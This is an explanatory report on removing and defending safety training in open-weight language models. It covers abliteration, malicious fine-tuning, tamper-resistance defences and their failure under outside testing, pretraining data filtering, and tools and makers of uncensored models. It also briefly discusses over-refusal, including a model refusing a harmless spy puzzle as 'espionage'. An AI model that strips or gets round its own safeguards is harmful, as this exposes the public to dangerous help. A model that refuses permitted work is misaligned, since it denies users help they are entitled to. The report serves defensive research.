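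Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing can lower the quality of its answers more than removing a well-chosen refusal direction does. Dombrowski and colleagues modified Llama 3 models both ways and had a judge model rate their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models, while the versions with the refusal direction removed scored about the same as the originals. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also lowered the ratings, so the losses probably came from the training itself rather than from the loss of refusals.

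Multiple-choice scores barely changed in the same models. Some earlier studies used multiple-choice tests such as MMLU to show that fine-tuning had preserved a model's ability, so they could have missed a decline in its written answers.

### Changes where there was nothing to refuse

Tests with correct answers also can't detect a change in how a model makes judgement calls. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such a change in share-price forecasts by comparing a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with a published abliterated version of each. Using identical briefing material, the models bet on whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. They made five bets on each share in each of 18 weeks, or 5,400 bets per model. The original models never refused, so any difference between them and their abliterated versions was a side effect of abliteration.

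For each bet, the model produced a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence criticism of its decision. The table shows how the abliterated versions differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

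Both abliterated models were more optimistic, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Fafuła had preregistered this prediction. The other rows are exploratory, and the list of doubt words was compiled after the experiment. Stated confidence rose in one model and fell in the other, so "less inhibited" is a poor description of the edit's effect.

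Every model forecast about as well as a coin flip, so the optimism did not reflect any skill. General damage to the edited models doesn't seem to explain it either, because they still followed the required answer format every time.

To rule out other causes, Fafuła discarded the first run of the modified Gemma, because the uploader's copy included an outdated template that garbled the instructions, and repeated it with the correct template. But the experiment covered only two edits, both by the same uploader, and did not compare them with random changes of equal size, like the shuffled rounding errors Kaya used to study quantization. The results are good evidence that these two abliterated models make different decisions from the originals, but not that removing refusals generally makes models optimistic.

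### Why the gap grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the two parts of the safety gap separately. They used 283 questions written by a language model to measure compliance with requests about biological weapons, and the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure knowledge. WMDP is a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves. The researchers scored the model on which of the four options it gave the highest probability, so refusals couldn't affect the result.

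Most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests. After removal of their safety training, compliance reached as much as 95 percent, and accuracy on the WMDP benchmark hardly changed. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55 percent for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85 percent for the one with 405 billion. If compliance rose from 5 to 95 percent in both, the gap (the increase in compliance multiplied by accuracy) would be 0.90 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77 for the largest. Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern.

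This comparison understates the gap in knowledge between the two models, because random guessing scores 25 percent on a test with four options. Measured as a share of the possible improvement over guessing, the small model scores (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40 and the large model scores 0.80, which is twice as high.

Tests of the models as released would not have revealed the difference, because refusals kept the product of compliance and accuracy below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion weights, where the original model already complied more often. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that testing only the safety-trained version is misleading when anyone can download the weights. They found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the refusals removed.

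The estimate is still only a proxy, because multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model handles dangerous requests as well as it handles harmless exam questions. If it handles them less well, the estimated gap will be too large. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than guiding someone through a long procedure. A better test would use realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts, but Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark and point out that publishing one could be a security risk.

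### Compliance without competence

Some tests suggest that a model's task performance can improve only slightly even when its compliance rises sharply. Young cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The 10 percent compliance rate and the 46 percent score can't both come from the same requests with refusals scored as zero, because the score could then be no higher than 10 percent. Presumably the model was already willing to do most of the scored work. If so, refusals did little to lower its score, and removing them could not raise it much.

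Other results are consistent with this. In another study that Young cites, abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. The gpt-oss-20b model that Russinovich and colleagues retrained also did much worse on the benchmark that accounted for the quality of its answers.

Getting around a refusal can also make the answers worse. Young cites work in which researchers trained models to refuse harmless topics, so that they could safely check the answers, and then jailbroke the models. Accuracy fell by up to 92 percent, but that figure is for jailbreaks and doesn't apply to abliteration.

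### GLM-5.3

Cybersecurity offers a more direct test of harmful ability, because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) either works or doesn't. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai and compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its skill at building exploits.

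*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7 percent). The difference of 1.5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3. On a harder set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

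The Anthropic team also abliterated GLM-5.3. Its refusal rate on clearly harmful requests fell from over 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent, and its score on science questions did not drop. The work took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400, though the team estimated that experienced people could do it for $1,200. The science score suggests that the modified model would still be capable enough to help an attacker, but it is indirect evidence, since Young's mathematics scores show that an edit can damage multi-step work more than other abilities.

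The gain from the edit depends on what it is compared with. The team ran a simulated attack 50 times for each method, and the edited model complied every time. The unedited model complied 64 percent of the time when told it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and 92 percent of the time when the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning. If the model's ability, *a*, stays the same, the edit adds (1.00 − 0.64)*a* = 0.36*a* for someone prepared to lie to the model, and more than twice that for someone who would only have asked directly. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

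Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so, as Vonk points out, its warning also serves its commercial interests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.3 independently. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, but put it about four months behind the best American models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 percent on ExploitBench, the benchmark used for the 410 attempts, and the best American model scored 100 percent. On a second benchmark, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4 and 44.4 percent.

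CAISI scored GLM-5.3 five times as high on ExploitBench as Anthropic did because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic included every attempt and counted only complete exploits. Both agree that the model can do serious offensive work. They differ more on how close it is to the frontier, partly because CAISI compared it with the best American scores, while Anthropic compared it with a model announced five months earlier.

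### Training a model to be more dangerous

Someone who has the weights can also train the model to be better at the harmful task. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning, which aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI gave the model web access and used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, it had the model write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking puzzles.

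The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell below the company's "High" threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This test was more demanding than removing refusals alone, because it covered both parts of the gap. The team used OpenAI's own training system, which few attackers could match, but OpenAI also wanted to release the model.

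*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's closed frontier model, on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which were already public, performed about as well as gpt-oss, which is partly why gpt-oss did not advance the frontier.

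GLM-5.3 is a clearer case of training that added ability. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with about 700 billion weights, and Z.ai attributes all of its improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities.

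The rise from 0 to 4 percent on Anthropic's harder test is thin evidence by itself. With one attempt per task, two equally able models would split four successes to none about one time in eight. But results from other tests are consistent with it. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outperformed GLM-5.2, at 32 percent, about half of GLM-5.3's 61.1. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

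Removing the refusals from GLM-5.2 would probably not have produced this improvement. The model seems to have scored zero on the harder test because it lacked the ability, not because it refused. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored zero when Anthropic tested it with its safeguards off.

The Anthropic team removed refusals for a few thousand dollars, which raised compliance by about 80 points or more but at best left the model's ability unchanged. Z.ai's training raised the ability itself, but it required the resources to build practice environments and run reinforcement learning on a very large model. OpenAI's experiment suggests that such training does not guarantee a large gain. Anyone who abliterates GLM-5.3 gets the benefit of Z.ai's training without repeating it.

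### How far open models have moved since gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI's conclusion applied to a model weaker than o3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on a cyber index from the research institute Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

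Open models can now also carry out some longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

A worst-case test like OpenAI's would therefore start from a much more capable model today, at least in cybersecurity. None of these comparisons covers biology, so they can't be used to update the gpt-oss biology result.

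## Tests of safeguards designed to survive modification

A few weight updates can undo ordinary safety training. Since 2024, researchers have built safeguards meant to survive more modification, but several that did well in their developers' own tests did much worse when other people attacked them. The most durable approach so far has been to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge at all, which protects against only some kinds of misuse.

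Most of these tests give the attacker's budget in fine-tuning steps, each one update of the weights. They measure the outcome as either the attack success rate on harmful requests or accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-known defence of this kind, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round of training they fine-tune a copy of it on harmful material for 64 steps, measure how dangerous the copy has become, and adjust the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be less dangerous. For weights θ, the training minimises

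λ₁ × average of *H*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *K*(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. *H* is high when the attacked copy has regained the dangerous behaviour, *K* is high when the unattacked model has lost ordinary abilities, and the two λs set their relative weight.

When *H* favoured wrong predictions, the model learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Favouring maximum uncertainty instead made the protection last for the whole simulated attack.

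Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR mainly to suppress knowledge in Llama 3 8B. They then attacked each version with 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, mostly for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25 percent. LLMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge, held up best among the alternatives they tested.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | LLMU, average after attacks |
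|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama 3 model.

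### Disrupting harmful representations

Other defences change the activations that harmful text produces inside a model. Circuit breakers are small matrices added to the model and trained so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations for harmless text stay the same. RepNoise, short for representation noising, pushes the activations for harmful questions towards random noise at every layer. If this removes the structure the model needs to produce harmful answers, an attacker should find it harder to restore them by fine-tuning.

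Circuit breakers were designed to resist hostile prompts, and they did not survive fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks on a Llama 3 8B model that had circuit breakers, the average attack success rate reached 84.8 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the same model without them.

*Representation Noising* (2024) reports that a Llama 2 model protected with RepNoise still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. However, its appendix describes a stronger attack that defeated the defence with the same number of examples. The appendix also reports that, under the same settings, the defence survived three passes through the harmful data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another.

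### How small changes overturn a claim

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the developers' tests of RepNoise and TAR on the published models. RepNoise's test code always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training settings, the most harmful result was about as bad as for Llama 2 without RepNoise.

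They also reran three of the attacks on TAR's biosecurity version, with 1,000 steps each. TAR's developers had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. In five runs with different seeds, the best result for every attack was above 60 percent, close to the accuracy of the original Llama 3. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, so they were accurate reports of single runs. But an attacker can try more than once, and an attack that works one time in five has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent tries.

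Switching from the developers' own training code to a widely used standard program made the attacks on both defences more reliable. A small change to the training schedule had a similar effect on TAR. Qi and colleagues found that change by studying TAR, which seemed to depend on making the attacker's first few training steps unstable. The new schedule avoided that instability.

The format of the questions could change the result. An early version of TAR scored about 25 percent on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but over 45 percent when the researchers put them in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the answers from the model's free-text responses. A later version fixed this but responded badly to harmless biology questions.

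Both defences were supposed to remove harmful information, but the most damaging results suggest they only hid it. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency and ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the material its developers had chosen as safe to keep largely restored its biosecurity score. Neither dataset contained the harmful information, so the models must still have contained it.

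Averages can hide failures as well. Of the 28 attacks in a later version of the TAR paper, 20 used the same biology dataset with different settings, and the paper's main result was the mean across all 28. Suppose 27 attacks leave accuracy at 25 percent and one raises it to 65. The mean is 26.4 percent, which looks like near-perfect protection even though an attacker could use the one attack that worked.

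Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts. To test a model fairly by that standard, testers have to state which modifications are allowed and how much effort the attacker may spend, then search widely within those limits. They need to repeat runs, use more than one implementation of each attack, and include attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. They should report the worst result as well as the mean, try several question formats, and check the model's ordinary abilities and whether unrelated training brings the suppressed behaviour back.

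The researchers tested only two defences, and for TAR only the version that suppresses knowledge. They also accept that such defences may make modification harder for some attackers, or keep other users from weakening a model's safeguards by accident.

### Weight edits against fine-tuning defences

Tests of fine-tuning defences long left out abliteration, although it takes less compute than fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried it against five defences on Llama 3.1 8B. One, the "self-destructive" defence SEAM, trains a model so that any step towards harmful answers also damages its general abilities. Abliteration succeeded on 79 to 98 percent of harmful requests, depending on the defence, compared with 99 percent for the undefended model.

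Kuo and colleagues then proposed their own remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It simulates an edit at each training step, as TAR simulates fine-tuning, and makes harmful answers less likely in the edited model. The table shows attack success rates from the same experiment.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
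| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

Each defense helped mainly against the attack used in its training, and ART gave no protection against fine-tuning. Even with both defenses in place, the more effective attack succeeded two times out of three.

The percentages for abliteration are high partly because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit, each affecting a single layer, and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. In a separate experiment on the same base model, this method gave attack success rates of 73 percent against SEAM and 26 percent against TAR. With a single edit chosen in advance, the rates were 58 and 6 percent. TAR resisted the single edit quite well, but its accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, was only 47.4 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for the undefended model, so some of its resistance may reflect damage to the model. TAR's rate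 under abliteration was 26 percent in this experiment and 83 percent in the other, in the same paper and on the same base model, so neither figure should be treated as a fixed property of the method.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more broadly that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because someone running a model at home can manipulate its prompts or activations instead, which requires far fewer resources and no changes to the weights.

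### Making refusal harder to remove

Standard abliteration relies on estimating the refusal direction. Some defences make refusal depend less on that direction, and others make the direction harder to find.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes training models on extended refusals, which give a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a brief ethical reason. This should spread the refusal signal over many more tokens than a usual refusal does. The training set had 10,000 examples, including ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

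All three models trained this way refused every harmful request in the test before abliteration. Afterwards, Llama 2 7B refused 92.7 percent, Qwen2.5 3B 90.9 percent and Qwen2.5 1.5B 96.7 percent. According to Young, refusal rates fell by at most 10 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent for models without the defence. Abliteration also raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 26.7 to 49.5, but barely affected Qwen2.5 3B. An attacker could therefore have edited Qwen2.5 3B more heavily before ruining it, and the published figures don't show what effect that would have had.

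In training under ablation, a more direct approach, the developer removes the refusal direction from the activations during safety training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Young cites a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which this cut the success of an ablation attack on Llama 3 8B from 53 to 10 percent. In a related method by Xie and colleagues, which removes the direction at random during training, attack success fell by about 95 percent. ART uses the same idea but reduced attack success less, perhaps because its developers counted the most successful of many edits. On Gemma 3 1B, it lowered abliteration success from 93 to 49 percent but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from zero to 11 percent.

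Decoys mislead the attacker's measurement without changing the refusal mechanism. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) keeps the original weights frozen and adds signals that differ strongly between harmful and harmless requests but lie at right angles to the real refusal direction. An attacker who compares the two groups of requests then finds and removes mostly decoys.

The decoys work better when the direction the attacker removes overlaps less with the real one. At a cosine similarity of 0.4 between the two, about 92 percent of the real direction's length survives. Young reports that the decoys cut the success rate of an attack with Heretic on Llama 3 8B from 88.7 to 18 percent.

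Another kind of decoy is designed to work after an attacker has removed the model's refusals. Young cites a 2026 method by Russinovich that makes the stripped model answer most hazardous requests with false information. Because the method does not try to preserve refusals, a test that only counted them would score the defence as a failure.

Evidence for all these defences is thin. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes another defence against abliteration, surveyed earlier ones and found that developers had tested each against at most one abliteration attack. Decoys are especially vulnerable to a change of method because they work by interfering with the estimation of a direction. Young points out that such defences may lose their value if removal no longer relies on a direction, as is already the case with ARA.

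After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, every defence that *INSEP* compared had a harm score within 0.07 of the undefended model's. *INSEP* left fine-tuning out of its main evaluation because these differences were so small. A defence against abliteration may still deter people who can only run an automated editing tool, but it offers little protection against someone willing to fine-tune the model briefly.

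### Deep Ignorance

All the defences above start with a model that already has dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model never acquires it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

To build the filter, the team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The stronger version removed every flagged document, or 8.42 percent of documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a trained classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation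 used for training.

On the standard WMDP biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. So the team used two stricter sets. One had 868 questions that three other models could not reliably guess from the answer options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and required the model to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

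The filtered models scored near chance on the second set, and their general abilities showed no measurable decline. They then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter removed. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't raise their scores either, unlike in the tests of TAR and RepNoise, so it looks much more like the filtered models really lack the knowledge.

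For comparison, the team applied circuit breakers to a model trained on unfiltered data, with and without an extra stage of adversarial training. Before tampering, these models did about as well as the filtered ones. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled the circuit breakers. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the best defences added after training, which had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives the same figure, but the institute took part in the study, so this is not independent confirmation.

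An attack that optimised changes to the model's activations instead of its weights did better, recovering a good deal of accuracy on the multiple-choice set but not on the other. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to exploit clues in the answer options.

The team also tried replacing the filtered text with false biology written by a language model. This didn't improve on filtering, and often raised the models' scores. The false text may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

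### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstract. A filtered open-weight model with web search could therefore make up for some of its missing knowledge, at least where the information is easy to find. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had yet tested how a model without knowledge of a subject compares with one that has it when both can search.

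Filtering also seems to do little to prevent harmful behaviour that doesn't depend on specific facts. Earlier studies removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one set of those models, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant. Their explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. If they are right, filtering affects the safety gap by lowering a model's accuracy on dangerous tasks, but it can't preserve the model's refusals to attempt them.

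Cybersecurity is a harder case for filtering than biology because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability also came from practice after pretraining, which a filter on pretraining text would not have affected. Even in biology, the results may depend on how the filter works. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and that filtering niche scientific topics has worked less well than filtering whole domains.

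Ten thousand steps is a small amount of training in absolute terms, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much data an attacker would need. Their models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained to follow instructions. A larger model might learn more from whatever the filter misses.

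### Unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues find that new defences perform much worse in outside tests than their developers report. Papers on new defences often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack them, the best defences added after pretraining last only several hundred training steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse methods for removing knowledge. Hundreds of steps and fewer than 100 examples are compatible figures, because an attacker can train on the same examples many times. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, which could be 48 passes through a set of 100. Casper worked on both reviews and on *Deep Ignorance*, so their agreement is not fully independent.

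Nobody has compared all the main defences under the same attacks, and researchers don't agree on whether to measure an attacker's budget in steps, tokens, computation or human effort. Researchers have tested most defences only against fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging, quantization and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an old one) among the modifications not yet tested systematically. Training against a wider range of attacks might produce broader resistance, but some kinds of knowledge may remain recoverable whatever method is applied after pretraining.

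Researchers still don't know whether a model trained on filtered data can work out dangerous facts from harmless documents, or how thorough a filter has to be as models get better at learning from few examples. Filtering mistakes are expensive to correct because a developer may discover them only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before publishing the weights. They also question whether withstanding even thousands of fine-tuning steps makes a safeguard a serious barrier, since such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

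## Who makes uncensored models, with what tools, and why

Outside research laboratories, hobbyists, independent developers and a few companies make uncensored models, and many of them explain publicly how and why they do it. Their blog posts, model descriptions and interviews are good evidence of when a method spread, who borrowed from whom and how makers want others to see their work, but weaker evidence of what the makers did. These sources can't show why other people download the models.

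It is often unclear who made an uncensored model or how. 10a Labs found no sign of the technique used in the descriptions of 21 percent of the original uncensored models it catalogued. One uploader never named his tool, so dreamfast's *reaper-abliteration analysis* inferred it from metadata and recovered code. Model names can also be misleading. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) describes five "uncensored" models that carried malware. One had the name of a prolific maker, huihui-ai, in its title but came from another account.

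### Deleting refusals from the training data

In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford explained how he made WizardLM-Uncensored and argued that such models should exist. WizardLM was one of several chat models whose developers had fine-tuned a pretrained model on questions and answers collected from ChatGPT. Some of the answers were refusals, so the models learned to refuse too.

Hartford deleted as many refusals and "biased answers" as he could find from WizardLM's training data, then repeated the training on what was left. Training the smallest version took about 26 hours on four data-centre GPUs. He adapted a script that others had written to uncensor a similar model, Vicuna. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise by their wording, but biased answers are not. A reader asked under the essay how Hartford could identify a biased answer, and whether he would just be adding his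 own bias.

Makers of abliterated models alter a finished chat model, but Hartford started again from the pretrained model and trained it without the examples that teach refusal. A model trained this way can still refuse. *WizardLM 7B V1.0 Uncensored*, a summary of one of his models by the hosting company Featherless, notes that no model can be "truly uncensored". Dolphin 3.0, from a family of models he made later, still refused many of the harmful requests in Orr's test.

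One of Hartford's reasons was what he called composable alignment. According to its description, *WizardLM 30B Uncensored* was meant to have no built-in alignment, so that people could add alignment "of any sort". He thought ChatGPT's answers reflected American popular culture and progressive politics, and wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and everyone else to have models of their own. He also conceded that popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. His argument explains why a developer might want to start with an unaligned model, but the model works without any added alignment, and users are not required to add it.

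Companies also supported some of this work. In the description of *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored*, Hartford thanks a company for sponsoring some of his computing. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, later commissioned a Dolphin model from him. That model combined fine-tuning with a weight edit. Nous Hermes, another long-running family of fine-tuned models, also dates from 2023. Its developer, Nous Research, is now involved in automating weight edits.

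### From training to weight edits

Arditi and colleagues first described the refusal direction in a blog post with a code notebook. A developer known as FailSpy adapted the notebook, and in June 2024 Maxime Labonne published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial that simplified FailSpy's version. Labonne presented the technique as a way to uncensor any language model without retraining it.

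Following the tutorial still required the ability to read code and judge the results. Labonne read his model's output with each of 20 candidate directions removed, and chose one whose removal produced uncensored answers to four test instructions. With so few instructions, an edit that left the model refusing 30 percent of harmful requests would still pass about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴), and trying 20 candidates makes it more likely that a mediocre one passes.

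The edit also lowered the model's scores on every benchmark Labonne ran. Although his tutorial was about avoiding retraining, he then trained the model with DPO for nearly seven hours on six GPUs, which recovered most of the loss, though not in grade-school mathematics. Labonne remarked that the technique showed how fragile safety fine-tuning was and raised ethical considerations, which he did not discuss.

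Other makers did their own research. *Projected Abliteration*, a post on Hugging Face, reports that conventional abliteration made Google's Gemma 3 incoherent, and that limiting the influence of extreme activation values prevented this. FailSpy used the same kind of edit to give a model a melancholy manner, a change unrelated to refusals.

A few accounts produce abliterated models in bulk. By March 2026, huihui-ai had published 192 original uncensored models, according to 10a Labs, and MuXodious had modified models from 72 families in 79 days. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 makers, 61 percent of whom had published only one uncensored model. Some makers still fine-tune on data without refusals, much as Hartford did in 2023, but abliterated models now outnumber other uncensored models on Hugging Face. That finding comes from NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the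 US Department of Homeland Security, and appears in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report.

### What automation changed

Before late 2025, someone who wanted to abliterate a model had to find the refusal direction, decide where and how strongly to remove it, and check that the model still worked. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's Heretic automates these steps, so the user only has to start it. It tries many versions of the edit and looks for one that leaves few refusals while keeping the model's output close to the original's.

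Noam Schwartz, who heads Alice, the safety company that ran Orr's test, told NPR that removing safety training once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. He said anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it, though this can be true only of small models. According to the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist used Heretic to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The number of makers that 10a Labs could identify rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055 after Heretic appeared, although new models and the hub's growth may explain some of the increase.

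Automated tools let people edit a model without understanding it, but editing one as large as GLM-5.3 still takes expensive hardware. Automation also didn't make users better at judging the result. Heretic counts stock refusal phrases, which is an unreliable measure for edited models, and a person who lets it choose the edit may never read the model's answers, whereas Labonne had to read some.

Nous Research gives its software agent instructions for running OBLITERATUS, an open-source tool from 2026, when a user asks in ordinary language to "uncensor" a model. The user doesn't have to type a command or know that abliteration exists.

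Legal pressure has so far affected the finished models more than the tools. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that a firm representing Meta sent Weidmann's project a legal notice in 2026, and that the project removed all its Llama derivatives. Anyone with Heretic and a copy of Llama could recreate them. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available even if hosting sites removed abliterated models.

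### Mistaken refusals, fiction and ownership

Many people who would never ask for anything dangerous have had a harmless request refused. Hartford found an example in WizardLM's training data, where a user asked for help with a puzzle about a spy who hides a message in a list of quotations about success. The response was a refusal to assist with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". Mistakes like this are a good reason to train models to refuse more accurately, but a weaker reason to delete every refusal, because that removes the justified ones too.

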